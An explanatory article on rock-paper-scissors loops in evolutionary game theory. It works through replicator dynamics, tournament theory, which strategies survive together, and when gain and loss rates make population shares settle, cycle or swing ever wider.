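# Rock-paper-scissors loops among strategies and whether they make populations oscillate

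## What does it mean for strategies to beat one another in a circle?

Cyclic dominance is a relation among three or more strategies in which each one beats the next and the last beats the first. The standard example is rock-paper-scissors. Paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors, so no choice is best against everything. The review *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues, 2014) lists natural examples including the mating habits of a lizard, strains of bacteria and marine organisms that overgrow one another.

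Two children playing rock-paper-scissors start afresh every round, but in a population, earlier contests affect later ones. If each individual keeps to one behaviour and the behaviours that do well become more common, rock spreads when most of the population plays scissors, and paper spreads once rock is common. Such a population sometimes cycles forever, but often it settles down, or the swings become so wide that some of the behaviours almost vanish.

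The theory that deals with these questions is evolutionary game theory, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in the 1970s. Classical game theory studies players who reason about what the other player will do. In the evolutionary version nobody has to reason. An individual simply has a strategy, meaning a fixed way of behaving that can spread to others. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, describe two routes by which it spreads: individuals may inherit it from parents who reproduced well, or they may copy it from neighbours who are doing better than they are. What an individual earns in an encounter is its payoff, and payoffs set how fast a strategy spreads. The fraction of the population that follows a strategy is that strategy's share. (Papers often call it a frequency or a population density.)

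Sigmund (2011), in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory*, gives ordinary rock-paper-scissors a payoff of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Each row below shows one strategy's payoffs against each of the three strategies.

| | meets rock | meets paper | meets scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock earns | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper earns | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors earn | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The simplest assumption about who meets whom is a well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to meet anyone else. A strategy's average payoff is then the sum of the payoffs in its row of the table, each weighted by the opposing strategy's share of the population. "Beats" describes only encounters between two strategies, so a strategy can beat another and still have a lower average payoff. If 10% of a population play rock, 20% paper and 70% scissors, rock averages 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 per encounter,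 scissors 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and paper 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6. Paper beats rock, but rock has the highest average payoff and paper the lowest because most of the population plays scissors.

### When one strategy beats another

Take two strategies, A and B, with these payoffs:

| | meets A | meets B |
|---|---|---|
| A earns | $a$ | $b$ |
| B earns | $c$ | $d$ |

A beats B when $b > d$ and $a > c$. The first condition lets A spread when it is rare, because almost every encounter is then with a B, so As earn $b$ while Bs earn $d$. The second makes B dwindle when it is rare, because almost every encounter is then with an A, so Bs earn $c$ while As earn $a$. If A's share of the population is $x$, its payoff exceeds B's by $x(a-c) + (1-x)(b-d)$, which is positive for every mixture when both conditions hold. In a population of only these two strategies, A therefore grows from any starting share until B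 is gone.

Paper beats rock because a rare paper-player among rock-players earns 1 while the rock-players earn 0, and a rare rock-player among paper-players earns −1 while the paper-players earn 0.

The two comparisons can also favor different strategies, in which case neither beats the other. This can happen because each does better when rare. Sigmund's example is the snowdrift game, in which an experimenter promises two players 40 dollars each if they come up with 30 dollars between them. If both contribute, each nets 25. If only one does, that player nets 10 and the other 40. If neither does, both get nothing. A rare contributor earns 10 among people who earn 0, and a rare non-contributor earns 40 among people who earn 25, so each strategy can spread in a population of the other. The result is stable coexistence, here with 40% contributing. At that mixture both strategies earn 16, and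 if either becomes rarer, it earns more than the other.

The other possibility is that each strategy does worse than the other when rare, so the winner depends on their starting shares. Sigmund illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player can, in every round, pay 5 dollars to give the other 15. Tit for Tat gives in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. The other strategy never gives. Over ten rounds, two Tit for Tat players earn 100 dollars each, two players who never give earn nothing, and in a mixed pair Tit for Tat loses 5 while its partner gains 15. A few Tit for Tat players among people who never give therefore do worse than those around them (−5 against 0), as do a few who never give among Tit for Tat players (15 against 100). The payoffs balance when Tit for Tat has a share of about 5.6%, and it takes over from any larger share.

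Between these cases lie the ties. If the same game lasts one and a half rounds on average, two Tit for Tat players earn 15 each, which is exactly what a partner who never gives would earn against one of them. That comparison is now equal, while the other still favours never giving. Never giving takes over all the same, from any starting share. This is a tied win: one of the two comparisons is equal, and the winner prevails on the strength of the other. (If both are equal, nothing happens at all, and any mixture stays as it is.)

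A loop is a set of strategies in which each beats the next and the last beats the first, though one of these matchups may be a tie. Players in the optional public goods game can contribute to a common pot, take from the pot without contributing, or stay out and accept a small fixed income. When only two strategies are present, free riders beat contributors, those who stay out beat free riders, and contributors beat those who stay out. The last matchup begins as a tie. Topaz (2025) explains in *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* that a lone contributor has nobody to play with and receives the same income as the people who stayed out. Contributors gain an advantage only once there are enough of them to meet one another.

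### How the shares change

To follow a population through time one needs a rule that turns payoffs into growth. The usual choice is the replicator equation, which Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, trace to a paper that Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker published in 1978:

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(\pi_i - \bar{\pi})$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of strategy $i$ and $\dot{x}_i$ is how fast that share is changing. The bracket is the difference between the strategy's payoff, $\pi_i$, and the population's average payoff, $\bar{\pi}$. A strategy that earns more than average grows and one that earns less shrinks, whatever its absolute payoff. The factor $x_i$ appears because new followers come from existing ones, as offspring or imitators, so a strategy with twice as many followers gains new ones twice as fast. It also means that a strategy with no followers never appears. The equation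 assumes a population so large that chance has no effect, so a share may become tiny but never reaches zero.

If a share $x$ of the population plays paper and the rest play rock, paper earns $1-x$, because it wins only against rock, and rock earns $-x$. The average is zero, since every gain is somebody else's loss, so the equation becomes $\dot{x} = x(1-x)$. Paper grows slowly while it is rare, fastest when the two are equally common, and slowly again when little rock is left to replace. Starting from 1%, paper takes about 4.6 units of time to reach half the population and another 4.6 to reach 99%.

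If paper earns 0 against rock instead of 1, while rock still loses 1 to paper, paper's win becomes a tied one, because a rare paper-player among rocks earns exactly what the rocks earn. The equation becomes $\dot{x} = x^2(1-x)$. Paper still takes over from any positive starting share, but growing from 1% to one half now takes about 103 units of time instead of 4.6. Growing from one half to 99% takes about 5.6, compared with 4.6 before. A diagram that shows only which strategy beats which would look the same in both cases.

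### The triangle of shares

With two strategies a single number gives the state of the population, and one can draw it as a point on a line. Three shares that add up to one need a triangle. Each corner stands for a population in which everyone follows the same strategy, each side for populations from which one strategy is missing, and the inside for mixtures of all three. The closer a point lies to a corner, the larger that strategy's share. The mixture of 10% rock, 20% paper and 70% scissors sits towards the scissors corner, and equal thirds sit in the centre. As the shares change, the point traces a path. (Four strategies need a solid figure, the tetrahedron, and beyond that drawing fails.)

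In this picture, a loop of three strategies moves the population in one direction around the edge of the triangle, from rock towards paper, from paper towards scissors, and from scissors back towards rock. The coexistence point lies inside the triangle. It is the mixture at which all three strategies earn the same payoff, so the population stays still there. In the ordinary game, this point is the centre. From anywhere else inside the triangle, the population circles the coexistence point in the same direction as along the edge. When scissors are common, rock rises, then paper, then scissors again.

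### Four things that "oscillate" can mean

All of this leaves open whether the path closes on itself, winds inwards or winds outwards, and people use the word "oscillate" for each.

The swings may fade, with the population circling the coexistence point in ever smaller loops until it settles into a fixed mixture. An observer would see oscillations early on but not later.

The swings may also keep a constant size set by the starting point, as they do in the ordinary game. Sigmund shows that the product of the three shares never changes, so the population must return to where it began. If half the population starts with rock and a quarter each with paper and scissors, every strategy's share swings between about 19% and 50%. If the shares start at 40%, 30% and 30%, they swing only between about 27% and 40%. A population pushed from one of these cycles to the other stays on the new one.

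When the swings grow, the population moves ever closer to the edge of the triangle, a circuit through the three single-strategy corners known as the boundary cycle, or heteroclinic cycle. Near a corner, where almost everyone follows one strategy, little changes for a long time. The population then crosses quickly to the next corner and stays there even longer. In the mathematical model, no strategy is ever lost, but in a real population, a share that keeps shrinking eventually falls below one individual, and the strategy disappears.

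The last meaning is the limit cycle, an oscillation of fixed size to which the population returns after a disturbance. On a graph it can look just like an oscillation whose size depends on the starting point, so telling them apart requires disturbing the population and seeing whether the original oscillation returns. A limit cycle is probably what most people have in mind when they imagine a population that cycles by nature. But Hofbauer and Sigmund note that under the replicator equation a game with three strategies never has a limit cycle, whatever its payoffs. Chakraborty, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Oscillatory evolutionarily stable state and limit cycle in replicator dynamics*, put the minimum at four strategies.

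A loop among strategies does not guarantee that their shares of the population will oscillate. *Network Structures between Strategies in Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma Games* (2014) compared 25 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, found several loops, and suggested that the shares might therefore oscillate. They did not oscillate in a simulation that started with all 25 strategies equally common, because the strategy with the key role in the loops quickly declined. Three strategies from one loop did oscillate when simulated on their own from a suitable starting point.

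Even with only three strategies, a loop can produce different kinds of swing. *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (Zhou, 2016) uses a payoff table in which a draw pays each player 1, a loser gets 0 and a winner gets an adjustable amount, $a$. Any $a$ above 1 makes rock beat scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beat rock. When $a$ is 3, the swings fade and the population settles at equal thirds, but when $a$ is 1.5, the swings grow. When $a$ is exactly 2, the game is the ordinary one with 1 added to every payoff, and the swings stay the same size. The result depends on how the gains round the loop compare with the losses, which we cannot work out from the arrows because they show only which strategy wins, not by how much.

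## When do pairwise wins contain a loop, and which strategies can survive together?

A tournament is a diagram with one arrow for every pair of strategies, pointing from the winner to the loser. The name comes from round-robin sport, where every player meets every other once. A game with $n$ strategies has $n(n-1)/2$ arrows, so rock-paper-scissors has three. The arrows alone determine whether there is a loop, and with one extra assumption about payoffs they also determine which strategies survive.

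### Rankings and loops

A tournament has no loop exactly when its strategies can be ranked so that each one beats all those below it. If such a ranking exists, every step from a strategy to one it beats goes down the ranking, so no path of such steps can return to its start. Conversely, suppose there is no loop. A path that starts at any strategy and moves each time to one that beats the current one can never revisit a strategy, so it must stop at a strategy that nothing beats. Every pair has a winner, so this strategy beats all the others and goes at the top of the ranking. Repeating the argument with the remaining strategies completes the ranking. The $n$ ranked strategies have $n-1$, $n-2$, and so on down to 0 wins. Scholes (2002), solving a problem from the Putnam mathematics competition, shows that any other list of win counts guarantees a loop of three.

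In a full tournament, where every pair of strategies has a winner, a loop of any length implies a loop of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and so on back to A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a loop of three. If A beats C, removing B leaves a loop that is shorter by one strategy. Repeating this step eventually produces a loop of three, so checking the triples is enough to tell whether a tournament contains any loop.

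To count the loops of three, it is easier to count the triples that are not loops. In a triple without a loop, exactly one strategy beats the other two, and in a loop none does. A strategy that beats $s$ others is therefore at the top of $s(s-1)/2$ loop-free triples, one for each pair it beats. If strategy $i$ beats $s_i$ others,

$$\text{loops of three} = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{s_i}{2}.$$

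Beineke and Harary (1965), in *The maximum number of strongly connected subtournaments*, used this count to show that loops of three are most numerous when the win counts are as equal as possible. Rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, an extension of the children's game to five gestures, has perfectly equal win counts:

| Gesture | Beats |
|---|---|
| Rock | scissors, lizard |
| Paper | rock, Spock |
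| Scissors | paper, lizard |
| Lizard | paper, Spock |
| Spock | rock, scissors |

The five gestures in rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock form ten triples. A triple has no loop when one gesture beats the other two. Each gesture beats exactly two others, so five triples have no loop and the other five are loops. The loops are rock-scissors-paper, rock-lizard-paper, rock-lizard-Spock, scissors-paper-Spock and scissors-lizard-Spock. Five is the most three-way loops that five strategies can have when one strategy in every pair beats the other. Each gesture belongs to three of the loops, so removing any one gesture leaves two.

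If a fair coin flip decided the winner of each pair, three strategies would form a loop with probability 1/4, because two of the eight possible outcomes are loops (one in each direction). Five strategies have $2^{10} = 1024$ possible tournaments, and only the $5! = 120$ rankings, about 12%, have no loop. For ten strategies, the chance of having no loop is about one in ten million.

Coin flips are a poor model of many contests, though. If a single quality such as size decides every encounter, the strategies form a ranking, however many there are. Loops become possible when several qualities matter. Suppose plant species compete for water, light and nitrogen, and the species that does better on two of the three wins. From best to worst, the order is A, B, C for water, B, C, A for light, and C, A, B for nitrogen. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, even though each resource alone ranks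 the three species. If the three orders are random and independent, such a loop arises with probability 1/18, compared with 1/4 for coin flips. In the experimental communities that *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities* cites, at most 0.3% of triples form a loop.

A loop need not contain a loop of three when some pairs are neutral, meaning that neither strategy beats the other. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, while A and C are neutral and so are B and D. These strategies form a loop of four with no loop of three inside it. The proof above doesn't apply because it depends on which of A and C wins. The counting formula also fails. Because no strategy beats two others, it gives four loops of three when there are none.

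### Who survives when every win is worth the same

Being part of a loop does not guarantee that a strategy survives. Suppose a fourth gesture beats rock, paper and scissors. Those three still form a loop, but the fourth takes over the whole population.

To find the survivors in general, let every win score +1, every loss −1 and every draw 0. An equilibrium is a mixture of strategies against which no strategy scores more than zero on average. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that at least one exists. In a full tournament there is exactly one, and it always contains an odd number of strategies. *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Brandl, 2016) credits Fisher and Ryan with proving uniqueness in 1992. *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* (2020) also credits Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton, who proved it independently in 1993 while studying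 voting, where the strategies are policies and an arrow means that a majority prefers one policy to another.

The proof depends on whether the determinant of the payoff table, a whole number, is odd or even. Every gain is another player's loss, so the average payoff in the population is zero. At equilibrium no strategy earns more than this average, so each strategy in the mixture must earn exactly zero. This gives one linear equation for each strategy in the mixture, with the payoffs as coefficients, the strategies' shares as unknowns, and zero on the right-hand side. If the determinant is not zero, the only solution is that all shares are zero, which is impossible because shares must add up to one.

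The determinant has one term, +1 or −1, for each way of rearranging the strategies so that none keeps its place. Two strategies have one such rearrangement, four have nine and six have 265. The count is always odd for an even number of strategies, and an odd number of +1s and −1s cannot sum to zero. The determinant is therefore nonzero, so an even number of strategies cannot share an equilibrium.

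The same fact shows that the equilibrium is unique. If there were two different equilibria, every strategy used in either one would earn zero against both, so the zero-payoff equations for these strategies would have two independent solutions. But dropping at most one of these strategies leaves an even number, whose payoff matrix has a nonzero determinant, so the equations can have at most one independent solution.

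An equilibrium of a game need not say anything about a population, but here it identifies the survivors. Zia (2011), in *General Properties of a System of S Species Competing Pairwise*, writes the growth of such populations in terms of the logarithms of the shares, which makes the equation simple:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln x_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j$$

where $a_{ij}$ is what strategy $i$ earns against strategy $j$. Now add up the logarithms, weighting each by the strategy's equilibrium share $p_i$. Because $a_{ij} = -a_{ji}$, the total $\sum_i p_i \ln x_i$ changes at the rate

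$$-\sum_j x_j\,\pi_j(p),$$

where $\pi_j(p)$ is what strategy $j$ earns against the equilibrium mixture. That payoff is zero for members of the mixture and negative for everyone else, so the total rises as long as any outsider is present. It cannot rise for ever, since the logarithm of a share is never above zero, and the outsiders must die out. The starting shares make no difference to who survives, provided every strategy is present at the start.

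The theorem implies, for example, that no tournament has four surviving strategies. A common variant of the children's game adds a well, which beats rock and scissors because they fall in, and loses to paper because paper covers it. Paper, scissors and well form a loop, and the equilibrium is one third of each. Rock beats scissors but loses to the other two, so against this mixture it earns −1/3 on average and disappears.

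In rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, all five strategies survive, with an equilibrium share of one fifth each. Chacón, González-Casanova and colleagues simulated a five-type tournament of this kind in *Dormancy stabilizes non-transitive competitive dynamics* (2026) and saw the shares orbit around this equilibrium. Five strategies can also survive with unequal shares. If three strategies that form a loop among themselves replace rock in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, each of the three has an equilibrium share of 1/9, while paper and scissors have 1/3 each.

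### How many survive in a random tournament

In 1995 Fisher and Reeves worked out the distribution of the number of survivors when a coin decides every pair. Each odd-sized set of the $n$ strategies has probability $2^{-(n-1)}$ of being the surviving one. Brandl's argument for this first considers a set of $k$ strategies on its own, with $k$ odd. The equations for coexistence have one solution, up to a multiplying factor, and all $k$ can coexist only if every entry in it has the same sign. Reversing all of one strategy's results flips the sign of its entry and leaves the others unchanged, so every pattern of signs is equally likely, and the chance that all signs agree is $2^{-(k-1)}$. Each of the $n-k$ outsiders must also lose on average to the mixture. Reversing an outsider's results turns an average gain into an average loss, so each loses with probability 1/2. Multiplying these probabilities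 gives $2^{-(n-1)}$, whatever $k$ is.

With three strategies, all three survive with probability 1/4, the chance of a loop found above. With five, the probability is 5/16 that one survives, 10/16 that three survive and 1/16 that all five survive. On average, half of the strategies survive. With 20, between 7 and 13 survive about 94% of the time, and only one survives in about one case in 26,000.

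Laslier and Laslier (2013), in *Reinforcement learning from comparisons*, contrast the strategies that survive with the top cycle, the smallest group whose members each beat every strategy outside it. In a large random tournament, the top cycle typically contains every strategy, so every strategy lies on some loop, yet about half die out.

Allesina and Levine (2011), in *A competitive network theory of species diversity*, applied the theorem to ecology by treating species as strategies. Classical ecology has trouble explaining how thousands of tree species in the Amazon coexist while competing for a handful of resources. Allesina and Levine used the arrows to calculate how common each species would be, and found that when several factors limit growth, many species will most likely coexist. UC Santa Barbara's *Rock-Paper-Scissors Tournaments Explain Ecological Diversity* reports that two factors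 were enough for half the species to survive, however many there were at the start, if an advantage in one factor came with a disadvantage in the other. The researchers also reconstructed a network of competition from field data on tropical trees and marine invertebrates. The number of survivors in the model was always odd, but only when the limiting factors were evenly distributed.

### When wins differ in size

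Real wins differ in size, and this can change which strategies survive even if each strategy still beats the same opponents. Suppose scissors gains 3 and lizard loses 3 when they meet in rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, while every other win is still worth 1. Against equal thirds of scissors, paper and Spock, lizard now averages −1/3 instead of +1/3. Rock also averages −1/3, so both disappear and three strategies survive instead of five.

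The number of survivors is still odd, however. Brandl proves that a unique equilibrium contains an odd number of strategies whatever the sizes of the wins, as long as the loser always loses what the winner gains. If the equilibrium contained an even number, leaving out one strategy would leave an odd number. The equations that set the payoffs of these remaining strategies to zero would then have a solution other than all zeros, because swapping rows and columns in their payoff table reverses every sign, so with an odd number of rows the determinant equals its own negative and must be zero. Shifting the equilibrium slightly along that solution keeps the remaining strategies' payoffs at zero. Choosing the direction of the shift so that the omitted strategy earns no more than zero gives a second equilibrium, which contradicts uniqueness.

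*Higher-order interactions stabilize dynamics in competitive network models* (Grilli, Barabás and colleagues, 2017) reports the same result for a forest model. When a tree dies, two random seedlings compete for the gap, and each species has a fixed chance of beating each other species, anywhere from 0 to 1. When these chances are drawn at random, the number of survivors follows the Fisher and Reeves distribution exactly, and on average half the species survive. The number of survivors therefore changes little when wins differ in size.

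A more serious problem is that the model assumes all species die at the same rate and produce the same number of seedlings. According to Grilli and colleagues, if species differ in either, only one survives. Real tree species differ in both, so the simple tournament cannot by itself explain a diverse forest.

Chance in individual contests also affects how many species coexist. Larsen and Haine (2015), in *Competitive networks revisited*, repeated Allesina and Levine's tournaments, but let a species that was superior on two factors out of three win with probability 2/3 instead of every time. With two limiting factors, only 10–30% of the species coexisted. With more factors, an average of 2.1 to 2.7 species remained out of 10 to 30. These results seem to conflict with the forest model, in which chance also decides each contest but half the species survive. Part of the explanation is probably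 that Grilli and colleagues drew the odds for each pair independently. When shared factors set the odds, a species that is good at collecting water has an advantage over nearly every other species, which brings the tournament closer to a ranking.

Odd numbers also lose their special status when members of the same species harm one another at unequal rates. In *Emergence of unusual coexistence states in cyclic game systems*, Park, Do and colleagues (2017) studied models in which five species on an equal footing can end up only as three or five. They then gave each species in rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock a different rate of competition among its own members and varied one of the rates. All five species coexisted when that rate was between 1.8 and 2.4, four coexisted between 2.4 and 8, and above 8 only three did, and those three did not form a loop.

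### Rings

In a ring, each strategy beats only the next one, and all other pairs are neutral. Rock-paper-scissors is the ring of three. If every win is worth the same, a strategy earns the share of the strategy it beats minus the share of the one that beats it. Every strategy therefore earns zero when each one's two neighbours have equal shares. In an odd ring, this makes all shares equal, because moving two places at a time eventually reaches every strategy. In an even ring, those moves reach only half the strategies, so shares must be equal only within each of two alternating groups, and the population can be divided between the groups in any proportion.

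An even number can therefore coexist here, which the odd-number theorem does not forbid, because it requires a winner in every pair. But Grilli and colleagues point out that coexistence of an even number is fragile in their model, since a slight change in the odds drives at least one species extinct. In a ring of four, let A's win over B be worth $a$, B's over C $b$, C's over D $c$ and D's over A $d$. From the equation for the logarithms,

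$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(b\ln x_A + a\ln x_C\right) = (ac - bd)\,x_D.$$

If $ac$ is larger than $bd$, the left side keeps rising until D is gone. No remaining strategy then beats A, so A grows at B's expense until B is gone too. A and C are left, and they coexist because they are neutral toward each other. This happens even when every win is worth 1 except A's, which is worth 1.1.

In the model that Murdie, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Parity in Cyclically Competing Communities*, analysed, equal wins produce the same split. Here each species grows on its own up to a ceiling of 1, and only the species that beats it holds it back:

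$$\dot{u} = u\,(1 - u - \alpha v)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the densities of a species and of the one that beats it, and $\alpha$ is the strength of competition. When $\alpha$ is below 1, all species coexist in any ring. When it is above 1, a species cannot enter a community in which the one that beats it is at its ceiling, because its growth rate there is $1-\alpha$. A set of neutral species that keeps out all the others in this way is a stable alliance. In a ring of four there are two, A with C and B with D, and the starting densities decide which one wins. The name for this case is the "Hand of Bridge" model, after the two pairs of partners in the card game.

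An odd ring cannot have such an alliance. Each member beats only one outsider, so at least half of the species must be members to keep all the outsiders out. But two neighbours in the ring cannot both be members, because one beats the other, so at most half of the species can be members. The alliance would therefore need exactly half of the species, which is impossible when their number is odd. In a ring of five, 1 and 3 together keep out 2 and 4 but not 5, which enters and displaces 1. With 1 gone, 2 can enter and displace 3. The community keeps moving from pair to pair and returns to 1 and 3 after five replacements. When competition is strong, this sequence is the boundary cycle of the ring, with pairs of species in place of the single species of rock-paper-scissors. In a ring of three, the boundary cycle sets in when $\alpha$ exceeds 2.

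Murdie and colleagues also studied the change from a ring of three to a ring of four. They began with a loop of three species and a fourth that loses to one of them and harms none. They then gradually shifted the pressure on one species, $w$, from the species that beat it in the loop to the fourth species, until the four formed a ring. At $\alpha = 1.5$, all four coexist until about 52% of the pressure has shifted. Beyond that, sets of three become stable, and above about 78% only the two neutral pairs are stable. At somewhat stronger competition, with $\alpha$ between about 2.77 and 3, the four species settle into a limit cycle over a narrow range of intermediate shifts.

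## Does a rock-paper-scissors loop make population shares oscillate?

Under the replicator equation, which assumes an infinitely large, well-mixed population, a loop of three strategies always makes population shares oscillate. Whether the oscillations last depends on each strategy's gain rate, which is how fast it grows when rare among the strategy it beats, and its loss rate, which is how fast it shrinks when rare among the strategy that beats it. If the product of the three gain rates is larger than the product of the three loss rates, the oscillations fade and the population settles at the coexistence point. If it is smaller, the oscillations grow and the population approaches the boundary cycle. If the products are equal, the oscillations keep their initial size.

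### Gain rates and loss rates

The replicator equation depends only on payoff differences. If everyone earns 5 more whenever they meet a rock-player, each strategy's payoff and the population's average rise by the same amount, and nothing changes. One can therefore subtract from each column of a payoff table whatever the strategy in that column earns against itself, so that every draw becomes 0. Six numbers remain:

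| | meets rock | meets paper | meets scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock earns | 0 | $-a_R$ | $b_R$ |
| Paper earns | $b_P$ | 0 | $-a_P$ |
| Scissors earn | $-a_S$ | $b_S$ | 0 |

In a strict loop all six are positive. When almost everyone plays rock, the average payoff is close to zero, so a few paper-players multiply at paper's gain rate, $b_P$, and a few scissors-players decline at scissors' loss rate, $a_S$. In Zhou's table, a draw paid 1, a loss 0 and a win an adjustable amount. Subtracting 1 from every payoff gives a loss rate of 1, and wins of 3, 2 and 1.5 become gain rates of 2, 1 and 0.5. This is why the swings faded when a win paid 3, kept their size when it paid 2 and grew when it paid 1.5.

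At the coexistence point all three strategies earn the same. Setting the three payoffs equal gives shares in the proportions

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{rock:}&\quad a_P a_R + a_P b_S + b_R b_S\\
\text{paper:}&\quad a_S a_P + a_S b_R + b_P b_R\\
\text{scissors:}&\quad a_R a_S + a_R b_P + b_S b_P
\end{aligned}$$

Every term is positive, so a strict loop of three always has exactly one coexistence point, inside the triangle. Increasing one strategy's gain can raise the share of the strategy that beats it instead of its own. Suppose all six rates are 1 and rock's gain over scissors then doubles. The proportions become 4 : 5 : 3, so rock's share stays at one third, scissors fall to 25%, and paper, which beats rock, rises to 42%.

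### A race at each corner

The reason for comparing products is what happens near the corners of the triangle, where almost everyone follows one strategy. When a population arrives near the all-rock corner, scissors and paper are both rare, but scissors are declining while paper is growing. The population leaves the corner once paper becomes common, and by then scissors are even rarer. How much rarer depends on how fast scissors decline relative to how fast paper grows.

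Take 1% as the border between rare and common. Suppose that scissors have just dropped to 1% and that paper is $K$ times rarer than that. Paper then needs a time $T = \ln K / b_P$ to climb to 1%. Meanwhile scissors shrink by a factor of $e^{a_S T}$, which equals $K^{a_S/b_P}$. The journey along the edge to the all-paper corner takes a limited time, and changes the share of scissors by a roughly constant factor that matters less and less as $K$ gets larger. At the all-paper corner it is scissors that must grow back from rarity, while rock declines. The same calculation there gives the exponent $a_R/b_S$, and at the all-scissors corner it gives $a_P/b_R$. After a full circuit, $K$ has become about $K^\rho$, where

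$$\rho = \frac{a_S}{b_P}\cdot\frac{a_R}{b_S}\cdot\frac{a_P}{b_R} = \frac{a_R\,a_P\,a_S}{b_R\,b_P\,b_S}.$$

If $\rho$ is above 1, the rare strategy gets rarer on every circuit and the population approaches the boundary. If $\rho$ is below 1, the population moves away from the boundary. Suppose every gain rate is 1 and every loss rate is 2. If the rare strategy's share at one corner is a thousand times smaller than the share at the border, the strategy that is rare at the next corner has a share a million times smaller, and the one after that $10^{12}$ times smaller. With gain rates of 2 and loss rates of 1, the factor instead falls from a thousand to about 32, then 6, then 2.

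Because the exponents multiply, one corner with a low gain-to-loss ratio can outweigh the other two. If the losses are all 1 and the gains are 3, 1 and 0.3, the gains add up to more than the losses, 4.3 against 3, but the swings grow because the product of the gains is 0.9, which is less than 1. The value of $\rho$ depends only on the ratio of the two rates at each corner. Doubling every payoff earned against rock-players doubles both rates at the all-rock corner, so $\rho$ stays the same, although the coexistence point moves.

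The test extends to loops with a tied win. If the winner has no advantage while it is rare, its gain rate is zero, so the product of the gains is zero and the swings grow however large the other gains are. Gaunersdorfer (1991), in *Time Averages for Heteroclinic Attractors*, found that a rare strategy at such a corner needs a time proportional to $1/x$, rather than $\ln(1/x)$, to grow from a small share $x$, so the population stays there far longer. If instead the loser loses nothing while it is rare, the product of the losses is zero and the swings fade.

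The optional public goods game also has a tied win, but its payoffs come from groups instead of pairs, and the product test does not cover it. Topaz notes that, depending on the parameters, the population either cycles forever with an amplitude set by its starting shares or approaches the state in which everyone stays out.

### Three cases near the coexistence point

The comparison of products at the corners explains what happens far from the coexistence point, and the same comparison determines what happens near it. Topaz shows that the coexistence point repels the population exactly when the losses have the larger product. Nearby paths spiral whatever the six rates are, so a strict loop can never lead the population to that point without swings.

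The calculation is short if all gain rates have one value, $b$, and all loss rates another, $a$. The coexistence point is then equal thirds. Write $r$, $p$ and $s$ for the amounts by which the shares of rock, paper and scissors differ from one third, so that $r+p+s=0$. For small differences the replicator equation becomes

$$\dot r = \frac{a-b}{6}\,r + \frac{a+b}{6}\,(s-p),$$

with matching equations for $p$ and $s$. The last term makes rock grow when scissors outnumber paper. It drives the population round the centre without changing its distance from it. The term before it changes the distance, at the rate $(a-b)/6$, and does nothing else. One turn takes a time of $4\pi\sqrt3/(a+b)$, and over that time the size of the swings changes by a factor of

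$$\exp\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{\sqrt3}\cdot\frac{a-b}{a+b}\right).$$

| Gain rate $b$ | Loss rate $a$ | Period near the centre | Each turn compared with the last | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7.3 | 0.3 times as large | fixed mixture of equal thirds |
| 1 | 1 | 10.9 | the same size | closed cycle |
| 1 | 2 | 7.3 | 3.4 times as large | boundary cycle |

With gains of 2 and losses of 1, the swings fade fast. If rock starts 10 percentage points above one third, it is about 3 points above after one cycle and less than 1 point above after two. Someone who began watching after 15 units of time would see steady shares and might conclude that the strategies did not interact.

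Claussen and Traulsen (2007), in *Cyclic dominance and biodiversity in well-mixed populations*, explain intuitively why the size of the losses matters. When losses are large, the best policy is to avoid losing by staying with the majority, where most encounters are draws. Common strategies then become more common. When losses are small, winning now and then matters more, and the population can settle into a mixture.

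Hofbauer and Sigmund credit the full theorem on the three outcomes to Christopher Zeeman, who published it in 1980. In the theorem, an equivalent condition for the swings to fade is that the average payoff at the coexistence point is positive. Since draws count as zero, this means that the mixed population does better than one in which everyone plays the same strategy. Under the theorem, a coexistence point that attracts nearby populations also attracts every population that contains all three strategies.

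The product of the three shares gives a simple proof for equal gains and equal losses, and it works at any distance from the centre. That product is largest, at 1/27, when the shares are equal, and it is zero on the edge of the triangle. Sigmund shows that it grows at the proportional rate

$$\frac{b-a}{2}\left[(x_R-x_P)^2+(x_P-x_S)^2+(x_S-x_R)^2\right].$$

The expression above follows from adding the proportional growth rates of the three shares. The three payoffs sum to $b-a$, and the equation subtracts the average payoff, $(b-a)(x_Rx_P+x_Px_S+x_Sx_R)$, once for each share. The bracket in the expression is positive everywhere except at equal thirds, so the product of the shares rises until the population reaches the centre if $b$ exceeds $a$, and falls towards zero if $a$ exceeds $b$. If they are equal, the product is conserved, which gives the ordinary game its closed cycles.

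Those closed cycles are a borderline case. Hauert (2005), in *Rock-Scissors-Paper games*, describes them as structurally unstable, meaning that an arbitrarily small change to the rules can destroy them. If every gain rises from 1 to 1.05 while the losses stay at 1, each turn around the cycle is about 8% smaller than the last. At that rate the swings take about eight turns to halve, so in a short record they would be hard to tell from swings that last forever. Gains and losses are naturally equal when whatever the winner gains comes from the loser, as in a bet, but there is no particular reason to expect them to be equal otherwise.

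### Swings that grow

With gains of 1 and losses of 2, a population that starts one percentage point from the centre is about 3 points away after one turn and 11 after two. The approximation for small swings then fails, and the races at the corners determine the motion. After that, the population spends nearly all its time near the corners. Sigmund compares the pattern to punctuated equilibrium, the idea that evolution has long periods of little change broken by abrupt upheavals.

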